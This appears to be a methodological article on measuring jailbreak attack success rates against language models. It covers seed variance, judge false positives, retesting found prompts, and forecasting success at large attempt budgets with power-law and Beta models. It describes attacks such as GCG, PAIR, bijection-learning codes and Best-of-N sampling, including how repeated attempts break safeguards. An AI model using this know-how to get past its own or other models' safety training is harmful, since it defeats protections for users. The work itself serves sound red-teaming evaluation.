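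Published totals often don't contain enough information for a paired test. Beyer and colleagues compared two models on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. OpenAI's o1 answered about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222. An unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.12, so they considered the difference inconclusive. But both models were given the same prompts. If their outcomes differed on fewer than about 27 prompts, the difference would be significant in a paired test, and the totals allow anything from 10 to 46. Readers could run this test if researchers published the outcome for every request and seed.

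### Picking the best seed and stopping at a good result

A researcher who runs five seeds and reports the highest ASR overestimates what one run achieves. For five draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the two-group example with the same 100 requests, that is 3.8 points, so an attack with a mean ASR of 20.6% would appear to reach about 24%. The excess grows with the number of seeds, reaching 5.0 points with ten, because there are more results to choose from.

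Reporting the best of several seeds distorts a comparison most when only one side does it. Suppose a new attack is exactly as good as the baseline, but its developers report its best result from five seeds and run the baseline once. Each of the six runs is equally likely to have the highest ASR, so, ignoring ties, the new attack appears better five times out of six. The same bias arises unintentionally when researchers try several seeds while developing their own method and copy the baseline's result from another paper.

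Adding seeds until a result appears has a similar effect. Suppose again that two attacks are equally good, and that the researcher runs one seed of each, tests for a difference at the 5% level, and adds another seed of each if the difference isn't significant. A single test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the researcher may continue up to five seeds, the rate rises to 14%, and with up to ten, to 19%. Each test is correct by itself, but the researcher runs more of them until chance produces a significant difference or the limit is reached.

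Fixing the number of seeds in advance avoids this problem. An evaluator who doesn't know the variance can first run a small pilot, use it to choose S, and then run S new seeds for the result. If the evaluator wants to test after each of five seeds, a significance threshold of 1.6% for every test keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. In either case, the evaluator should report every seed they ran, including any they stopped early because the attack seemed to be failing.

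### Seeds are not settings

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* lists the random seed among GCG's parameters, along with suffix length and the number of steps. But an attacker can learn which suffix length works best and reuse it, while there is no reason to prefer one seed to another before running them. Averaging over seeds therefore estimates the result to expect from the next run, whereas an average over settings such as suffix length depends on which settings the researchers included.

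The paper's own experiments show that this dependence is strong. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested bijection learning, which teaches the target model a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 settings, varying how many letters stay unchanged and how many examples the model sees. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81 of 100 requests and the mean across all 36 settings was 16%, so their formula for variant sensitivity gives 0.80. The six strongest settings on this model all left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests were not encoded. The mean of those six is 66%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.19. Most of the reported sensitivity therefore comes from including codes that this model handled badly.

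They also tested nine single-stream versions of PAIR, combining each of its three attacker instructions with depths of one, two and three rounds. At a depth of three on Mistral-7B, the role-playing, logical and authority instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests. The paper doesn't report repeated seeds for any setting. The difference between 53% and 55% could easily be chance, and the authority instruction's lead is about two standard errors if run-to-run variation is as large as possible. The effect of depth is much clearer, since the authority instruction's success rate rose from 24% with one round to 69% with three.

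At least one of the three instructions succeeded on 88% of the requests, and the paper concludes that different instructions break different requests. But restarts with the same instruction also break different requests. If the three results were independent and all requests were equally hard, the combined success rate would be 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%. At a depth of one, the same calculation gives 49%, and the observed rate was 48%. These figures show that trying again helps, but they don't show that changing the instruction is the reason. To test that, an evaluator could run each instruction with three seeds and compare the requests broken by three runs of one instruction with those broken by one run of each.

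Fixing the seed helps researchers repeat a run, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox with 12 jailbreak attacks that stores all the settings of a run and every token sent to the target model. Other researchers can use this record to repeat the run, check it and look for errors in the code. A repeated run may still give a slightly different result, because some chat templates insert the current date and rounding can vary with the batch size, as in GCG. The developers tested Llama-3.1-8B under greedy decoding, comparing 256-token responses to prompts processed in batches with responses to the same prompts processed alone. The responses matched 19% of the time with a commonly used function and 71% of the time with the developers' own.

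Repeating a run exactly confirms the result for one seed but provides no information about other seeds. If seed 42 gives an unusually high ASR, every exact repetition will give the same ASR. An evaluator who wants a repeatable and representative result can choose a list of seeds in advance, publish it with the outcomes for every request, and report the mean with its standard error.

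## Keeping judge errors and lucky responses out of the count

Running more seeds narrows the error bar around an ASR, but the ASR still includes every response the judge accepts. The judge may mark a response as a success when it contains nothing harmful, and these errors should never count. The target model may also give a harmful answer that it would rarely give again to the same prompt. Whether to count such a lucky response depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

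### How restarts multiply false positives

Suppose a judge wrongly reports success on a share f of failed responses. If its errors are independent, they accumulate over k attempts just as real successes do, and the chance that it marks an unbroken request as broken is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With a false positive rate of f = 1% per attempt and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive on a request is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63.4% after 100. If an attack actually breaks 20 of 100 requests within 100 attempts, the measured count would be about 71.

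A judge's errors are rarely independent across attempts. At the extreme, a target with greedy decoding gives the same refusal every time and a judge at temperature zero gives it the same verdict, so a hundred attempts are no more likely to produce an error than one. More often, some requests tend to get responses that look harmful, such as fiction or general background, and the judge errs mostly on those. The table compares three judges with the same average error rate of 1%.

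| Failed attempts per request | Independent errors on all requests | 10% errors on a tenth of requests, none elsewhere | Always wrong on 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Clustered errors therefore distort the total less, but they tend to recur on the same requests when the seed changes. Errors can also become more frequent during a run. If the search uses the judge's score to choose its next prompt, it may drift towards responses that the judge wrongly marks as successful.

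Restarts amplify false positives but reduce the effect of many false negatives. If a judge has an independent 50% chance of missing each harmful response, it overlooks a request with one harmful response half of the time, but a request with five only 3% of the time. A judge that misses nearly everything is still a problem, even with restarts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier caught 97% of successes, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%.

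Precision, the share of reported successes that are real, depends on the attack as well as the judge. If a judge catches every success and wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, its precision is 92% when 10% of attempts succeed. When only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the same judge's precision is 9%, because false positives outnumber real successes ten to one. Attacks that send thousands of weak prompts have this problem.

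*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from five attacks on four open-weight models. The labels covered only responses that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with StrongREJECT in 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it also reports that labels became rarer from harmless to most harmful, which fits the counts. The human standard was lenient, since a partial answer or instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

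Four other judges then scored a balanced selection of these responses and were right only slightly more than half the time. This suggests that they are poor at classifying the responses that determine a many-trial ASR. Their accuracy on ordinary output could be higher, because the selection left out all the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. That correction works when a request has only one flagged response. If a request has several, at least one is more likely to be a real success. At a precision of 22%, five flagged responses would include a real success 71% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, and less often if the errors were clustered. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several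 flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### A hundred answers to an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2-7B answer 50 unmodified requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one accepted answer depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
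| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. For every request, at least one of the 100 answers contained none of these phrases, and some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

The 50% figure is harder to interpret because the paper is unclear about how many answers the Qwen3 judge scored per request. If it scored all 100, a false positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the figure without a single harmful answer. But the paper also describes the fine-tuned scorer as choosing the best candidate. If the Qwen3 judge scored only that candidate, there was one chance of a false positive per request, and harmful answers among the other 99 may have gone uncounted.

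The manual review is therefore the main evidence that the model complied with some of the requests. Its results largely matched the Qwen3 judge's on the cases that judge had accepted, but it used one author's subjective criteria. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. The result supports this, but the true share of broken requests could easily differ from 42%.

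### Why more seeds do not remove judge bias

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks on 25 models, with 300 requests and a verdict on every intermediate prompt. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the gap varied enough that the choice of judge can change a ranking. The gap reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it differed considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Some runs failed to finish, and there were no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

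Which judge is stricter can depend on the attack. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the fine-tuned classifier accepted none of the DeepInception results, while the Qwen3 judge accepted 37%. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the classifier accepted 63% and the Qwen3 judge 3%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses selected for the translation attack only translated the request back into English.

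Averaging over seeds removes only the errors that vary from one seed to the next. For one response per request, the expected reported rate is

reported ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. More seeds bring the average closer to this reported rate, which may be far from the true one.

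In an invented example, attack A succeeds on 40% of requests and attack B on 35%. The judge accepts 90% of each attack's successes, but it also accepts 5% of A's failures and 20% of B's, perhaps because B produces long stories. The expected reported rates are 39.0% for A and 44.5% for B. Running a thousand seeds would make the evaluator almost certain, wrongly, that B succeeds more often.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar distortion in a published comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated o1's behaviour safe on 87.5% of them and Claude's on 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% safe, and the difference was no longer significant. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. The automated figures are estimates read from a chart, but a small reading error would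 not explain why the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

true ASR = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical testing. In the example, it gives 40% for A and 35% for B if the evaluator uses each attack's own error rates. If the evaluator instead uses a shared FPR of 12.5%, the average of the two attacks' rates, it gives 34% for A and 41% for B, so the ranking stays wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines how shared error rates can distort comparisons between models. It also notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of TPR − FPR, so the correction is nearly useless when the judge performs close to chance.

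The error rates in the equation also have to be measured on the same unit as the success rate being corrected. A judge with an FPR of 1% on single responses has an FPR of 9.6% on requests after ten independent failed attempts. Correcting an ASR@10 with the 1% rate would leave most of the false positives in place.

### How often the target changes its answer

Even a perfect judge would give different verdicts on an unchanged prompt if the target samples its answers. The table, based on *The Instability of Safety*, shows the share of the paper's 876 unmodified requests for which the responses from five seeds at the same temperature did not all receive the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance).

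| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all four temperatures, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. Many of these changes involved partial answers. In one analysis, the average share fell from 24.9% with three labels to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

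Some flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such prompts.

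A second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, but most of that agreement was on refusals. At least one judge labelled 3,453 responses as compliance, and both did so for 1,417 of them, or 41%. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on apparent successes separately.

### Why a found prompt often fails on a second try

An attack keeps a prompt because it succeeded once, so that first success overstates how reliable the prompt is, much as the best of several seeds overstates how well an attack works. Suppose one prompt in a hundred works half the time and the others work once in 200 tries. About half of all first successes would then come from the weak prompts, because there are so many more of them. If the target model responded again to the prompts found this way, they would work about 25% of the time.

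In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, researchers took prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one to the same model 100 more times at a temperature of 1.0. Text prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Image prompts worked 25% of the time and audio prompts 15%.

At temperature zero, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. The average for text rose slightly, from 29% to 33% across the six models listed, although the table's caption gives 32% and 47%.

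### A procedure for checking successes

An evaluator can separate judge errors, lucky responses and repeatable prompts in five steps.

1. Save every attempt in order, with the prompt, the response, the score and any decision to stop. Continue after the first flagged response, at least until there are several or the budget runs out. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the search stopped at responses that people later rejected, which made the success rates of some models appear to level off.
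2. Send each found prompt to the target again, for example 20 times, with new seeds and the sampling settings that users would meet. Leave the original response out of this count.
3. Score the saved responses with a second judge that played no part in the search. Read the disagreements by hand instead of discarding them, since requiring both judges to agree would remove real successes that either one missed.
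4. Have people check flagged responses against a written definition of success, without knowing which attack produced them. Include a random sample of unflagged responses to look for missed successes.
5. Report how many requests the attack broke within its budget, and separately how often the found prompts worked again.

Step 4 is still necessary when the judges in step 3 agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

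Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. This can expose a badly biased judge, but it can't show that a judge is accurate enough for runs with many attempts. If the judge makes no errors on 100 failed responses, its true error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, it would mark about 95% of unbroken requests as broken after 100 independent attempts.

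It is often easier to check the successes directly. With 100 requests, people can read the first flagged response to each request and read another only if the first was flagged by mistake. This takes much more work when an attack makes 10,000 attempts per request, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses will produce about 100 false alarms for every request the attack failed to break. Reviewers can then use the second judge's scores to decide which responses to read first.

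An invented result for 100 requests shows what the report could contain.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The search judge flagged at least one response | 46 |
| A person confirmed at least one flagged response | 33 |
| The found prompt worked in at least 1 of 20 new responses | 27 |
| The found prompt worked in at least 10 of 20 new responses | 9 |

The discovery rate is 33%, including the six confirmed prompts that never worked again. They count because a prompt with a success probability of up to 14% can plausibly fail 20 times in a row. The third row also needs a human check, since a judge with an independent 1% error rate has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless responses.

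### Whether one success in ten tries is enough

A lucky response is usually a real success for an attacker who can try again. A prompt with a 10% chance of success will produce at least one harmful answer in ten independent tries 65% of the time, and refusals are easy to discard. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* even counts incomplete answers as successes if they contain relevant information, on the grounds that an attacker could use the fragments. One confirmed harmful answer also refutes a developer's claim that the model never provides such help.

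One success in ten tries is not enough to show that a particular prompt is reliable. It is compatible with a true success probability anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so it is weak evidence of how the prompt would perform for someone else. Such a prompt would almost never pass the ten-in-a-row rule of Monteuuis and colleagues if the rule were applied to new responses.

The attacker's advantage also depends on recognising the useful answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text can do damage by itself, whereas help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable. An attacker who wants an abusive message can read ten drafts and pick one, but someone who wants technical instructions may get several plausible answers and be unable to tell which, if any, is right.

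A prompt that works once in ten tries should therefore count as a success in ASR@10 if a person has confirmed the response. The evaluator should call it reliable only if it also works on most of the new responses.

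## Estimating success at budgets too large to run

An attacker with a script can send thousands of variants of one request, but an evaluator who has to test 100 requests or more may be able to run only 100 attempts on each. The exact estimator of ASR@k works only when k is no larger than the number of stored attempts. To estimate success at a larger budget, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve of ASR@k against k, and researchers disagree about which shape is right.

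### The power law for repeated attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported a regularity for text, image and audio prompts. As the number of attempts N grew, the negative logarithm of the ASR fell roughly as a power of N:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b differ between models. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken (0.105 compared with 0.100 at an ASR of 90%). The power law then means that every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, which is about 2 when b = 0.3.

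A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so it is easy to extend. The researchers fitted a line to the first 1,000 attempts with text prompts and predicted the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For image and audio prompts, they predicted the ASR at 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended with a high ASR.

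This pattern is surprising at first, because a single request doesn't follow a power law. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. At p = 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000.

The power law comes from the spread of p across requests. After N attempts, the attack has broken nearly all requests with p far above 1/N and few of those with p far below it. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with p below about 1/N. If each tenfold drop in this threshold reduces that share by the same factor, the unbroken share follows a power law in N. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected unbroken share is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 1/(N + 1). About 1% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000,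 even though each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially.

### The Beta model and SABER

Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the per-request success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. The parameter α controls how many requests have probabilities close to zero, and β does the same for probabilities close to one. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution gives

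1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). For large N, the unbroken share therefore follows a power law with exponent α, and β affects only the constant.

Let n now be the number of attempts that the evaluator has run on each request, and N the larger budget. The method has three steps:

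1. Count the successes s for each request.
2. Find the α and β that make all the counts together most probable. For one request, the probability of s successes is C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β), where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the Beta-binomial distribution.
3. Calculate ASR@n from the same attempts and extend it to N with the fitted α.

Step 2 uses the counts because the observed rates s/n are misleading when success is rare. A request with no success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, but its true probability could be 1% or 0.001%, and the Beta-binomial fit allows for both.

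The formula for step 3 follows from the power law. The unbroken share is about C × n⁻ᵅ after n attempts and C × N⁻ᵅ after N, so dividing one by the other removes C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵅ

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. If α = 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1⁰·⁴ = 0.398, which lowers it from 40% to 16% and raises the ASR to 84%. If α = 0.1, the factor is 0.794 and the ASR rises only to 68%.

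| α | ASR@1 in the Beta model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 3% | 60% | 84% | 94% | about 18,000 |
| 0.1 | about 35% | 60% | 68% | 75% | about 107 billion |

The attack with α = 0.1 starts much better but then stalls, because it breaks the easy requests almost at once and most of the others are close to unbreakable. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that a small α means risk rises slowly and a modest budget is not enough, although one passage in their paper says the opposite. The formula also explains the crossing they found on GPT-4.1-mini, where ADV-LLM (α = 0.16) led after one attempt but Best-of-N's random text changes (α = 0.37) later overtook it.

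The method also gives an interval for the forecast, based on the standard error of α. If α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for ASR@1,000 is 80% to 87%. This calculation assumes that the measured ASR@100 is exact and the Beta distribution is correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why the hardest requests decide the forecast

In the example, the forecast depends entirely on the 40% of requests that the first 100 attempts failed to break. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of breaking per attempt, another 900 attempts will break 59% of them and raise the ASR to 84%. If the chance is 0.01%, the ASR will reach only 63%, and if it is zero, the ASR will stay at 60%.

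It is hard to distinguish these cases from the first 100 attempts alone. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 100 attempts 90% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance does so 99% of the time. The Beta model's estimate of α comes largely from requests that succeeded a few times, so the model relies on the assumption that the distribution continues in the same way down to probabilities too small to measure.

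A good fit to the first 100 attempts is limited evidence for the forecast. Feng and colleagues tested the fit of the Beta distribution on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, and it passed in nine. The other three had borderline test results or too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%.

Adding requests improves the estimate more than adding attempts per request, because it shows the shape of the distribution better. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator whose benchmark has only 100 or 200 requests has to use the remaining budget for more attempts on each one.

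### A test from 100 to 1,000 attempts

For each of the 12 combinations, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 randomly drawn attempts per request and compared the prediction with the value from all 10,000.

The paper's abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline. Its introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract's figures are the ones to use because they match the averages of the results for the 12 combinations. However, each of the 12 errors is the difference between the true value and the average of five predictions, and averaging cancels some of the chance error. Judging by the spread of the five, a single SABER prediction would miss by about 1.7 points on average.

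The baseline is weak because it puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever breaking. A request with one success gets a rate of 1%, so the formula makes it almost certain to break within 1,000 attempts. In effect, the baseline predicts that the ASR stops rising after the 100th attempt, and its 12-point error is roughly how much the ASR rose after that.

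SABER's error is more informative than its lead over this baseline. In five of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 98%, so a forecast could be at most 2 points too high. SABER's mean error on the other seven was 2.3 points. The largest error was 6.1 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

The forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to be too low. In a safety evaluation, a low forecast makes the target model look more robust than it is.

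They also used the formula in reverse to predict how many attempts an attack needs to break 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The estimates are useful, but even the largest true number is only 2.4 times the measured budget.

### The dispute over the curve's shape

A power law requires some requests with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens if even the hardest request has a minimum success probability p_min. For large N,

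1 − ASR@N ≈ constant × N⁻ᵛ × (1 − p_min)ᴺ

where the exponent v depends on how many requests are almost as hard as the hardest. If p_min is zero, the last factor is always 1 and the power law continues. Otherwise, the last factor takes over after about 1/p_min attempts, and the unbroken share falls exponentially.

They tested this by sampling many responses to requests from AdvBench, a published set of harmful requests. Without an attack, the unbroken share on Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-32B roughly followed a power law. With a universal GCG suffix or a prompt from another attack, AutoDAN, the unbroken share fell much faster, in line with the exponential formula. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, even the hardest requests seem to have had a success probability of around 10% per attempt under GCG. If so, a power law fitted to the first few attempts would badly underestimate the ASR at 100 attempts. Their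 code could not resolve unbroken shares below about 0.1%, so the far end of their steepest curves is uninformative.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the explanation of the crossover. Biroli models a jailbreak as an escape over a barrier, as in the physics of particles leaving a trap, and assumes that barrier heights are normally distributed across requests. The success probabilities then follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution. As a result, the exponent keeps rising slowly with N, so the line on the logarithmic graph bends downwards.

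His main evidence comes from 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests. Each attempt added new random noise to the numerical representation of the request, which requires access to the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent measured at each budget was as follows:

| Attempts | Judge: Granite Guardian | Judge: HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
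| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The Beta model also predicts that the exponent rises at first, but that it levels off at α once N is much larger than β. The measured exponents show no sign of levelling off. If the exponent had stayed at 0.49 after 100 attempts, the unbroken share under the first judge would have fallen about fivefold by 3,000 attempts. The measured exponents imply a fall of about tenfold. Starting from an ASR of 60%, the fivefold fall would raise the ASR to 92% and the tenfold fall would raise it to 96%.

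A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and SABER tended to be too low. Both extended a curve that was probably still bending.

Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, with some success probability p per attempt. After about 1/p attempts, that request accounts for most of the unbroken share, and the measured curve follows its exponential. Among random subsets of his 400 requests, the crossover came earlier in smaller ones.

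The ASR at which the crossover starts can help test this explanation. The hardest request dominates only when about one request remains unbroken, so on a test set of 100 requests the effect should appear at an ASR of roughly 99%. An exponential fall that begins at 80% must have another cause, such as an attack that gives every request a substantial chance of success.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the formula from Halder and colleagues also describes a finite test set if p_min is the success probability for the test set's hardest request. They differ on whether harmful requests in general have such a minimum. Biroli did not repeat the experiments with GCG suffixes and describes his data only as consistent with a finite-size effect. His results are good evidence against a fixed exponent for random alterations, but they don't show what happens with a strong fixed suffix.

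Biroli also used results from 100 alterations to forecast results at up to 10,000, with two Qwen models and three ways of judging the responses. Depending on the Qwen model and judge, the Beta model's forecasts of the unbroken share were off by an average factor of 1.2 to 1.9, compared with 1.4 to 20 for a simple power law and 1.04 to 1.2 for his own model. His model also did better than the Beta model when he fitted it to half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

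But he fitted his model to 300 responses for each of 100 alterations, or 30,000 responses per request. That is more than the 10,000 attempts he was predicting, though responses to the same alteration are less informative than separate attempts. An evaluator with only 100 attempts per request may not see the same advantage. The comparison also appears to use the fitted Beta distribution directly. Anchoring it at the measured ASR@100, as SABER does, might have reduced its error.

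### When extrapolation fails

**Some requests may be unbreakable.** A filter may block every version of a request, which makes its success probability zero. The Beta model has no place for such requests, so its forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N⁻ᵅ)

The ASR then levels off at 1 − π. If 30% of requests are unbreakable, it can never exceed 70%, but the ordinary formula with ASR@100 = 60% and α = 0.4 would predict 84% at 1,000 attempts and 97% at 100,000. π is hard to estimate because a long run of failures can't prove that a request's success probability is zero. When Biroli counted only responses that both of his judges flagged, all 10,000 attempts failed for 39 of 400 requests on Qwen2.5-3B, but each could still have a success probability of up to about 0.03%.

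**Attempts may depend on one another.** The formulas don't apply to successive prompts in a PAIR stream or successive steps of a GCG run, because these are not independent. Biroli excludes such attacks from his model.

The attempts used to make a forecast must be of the same kind as the attempts being forecast, even if they are independent. Suppose half of all random alterations of a request give each response a 2% chance of success, and the other half never work. With a new alteration each time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 responses to a single random alteration, the chance is 43%, because half of the time the alteration never works. An evaluator therefore can't use an α measured by resampling one prompt to forecast an attack that keeps changing the prompt.

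**False positives from the judge also accumulate with N.** The extrapolated curve can therefore rise towards 100% even if the attack never worked. If the judge has some chance of a false positive on every request, then every request has a minimum apparent success probability, which can produce an exponential crossover by itself.

This happened in Biroli's data. With Granite Guardian as the judge, the crossover on Qwen2.5-3B came after about 100 attempts. Biroli then read a sample of responses without seeing the verdicts, and weighted the sample to match the full set. Only 14% of the responses that Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, he could classify 97 of the responses that the HarmBench classifier had counted as successes, and only 2 of them were harmful, so almost every apparent success was an error on the requests that decide the forecast.

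The accuracy test by Feng and colleagues can't detect this problem, because it compares the forecast with later verdicts from the same judge. The choice of judge also changed the success rate they were trying to forecast. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1,000 was 97.6% and α was 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier as the judge, compared with 88.0% and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. Human reviewers should check the apparent successes before the evaluator fits a curve, starting with requests that have only one or two successes.

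**GCG evaluations rarely have enough restarts.** One hundred restarts on each of 100 requests would take 2.56 billion forward passes at the default settings, so a typical study has five restarts or fewer. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 159 requests, estimates of α and β from five tries per request varied widely. Estimates from ten tries were clearly better, and those from 50 were almost as good as those from 1,000. None of these studies tested forecasts over restarts of a search, so it isn't known whether the same curves apply to GCG.

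Even ten restarts can give a misleading forecast. The invented attack with 40 easy and 60 hard requests has an ASR@1 of 20.6% and an ASR@10 of 45.7%. A Beta distribution that matches both values has an α of about 0.19 and predicts an ASR@100 of 65%, but the true value is 78%. The prediction is too low because the 60 hard requests each have a 1% chance of success per run, and ten runs provide little information about them.

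An evaluator can look for such errors by forecasting a result that is already known. With 100 stored attempts per request, they can fit the model to ten of them, predict ASR@100 and compare the prediction with the measured value. If the prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust a forecast of ASR@1,000 made from all 100 attempts. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because the requests that determine ASR@1,000 are harder than those that determine ASR@100. The evaluator should therefore label any extrapolated ASR as a forecast and state the largest budget they ran alongside it.

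## Deciding whether a defence has held

If an attack fails on every request, the evaluator has no successes from which to forecast, and has to decide whether the defence stopped the attack or the search missed a prompt that works.

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. One response that a person has confirmed as harmful proves that the model has a weakness, and anyone can check this by reading the prompt and the response. A failed run proves only that one search, with one seed and one group of settings, found nothing. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) therefore argue, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, that an evaluator knows the test was strong enough if the attack breaks every request. They consider any lower success rate open to question unless someone can prove mathematically that no attack exists, and they know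 of no useful proof of that kind for leading language models.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to the pixels. Many published defences withstood the attacks in their own papers but fell to later ones. Beyer and colleagues attribute part of that field's slow progress to faulty evaluations. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described one cause, which they called obfuscated gradients. The defence spoils the gradient that the attack's search follows, but inputs that fool the classifier still exist.

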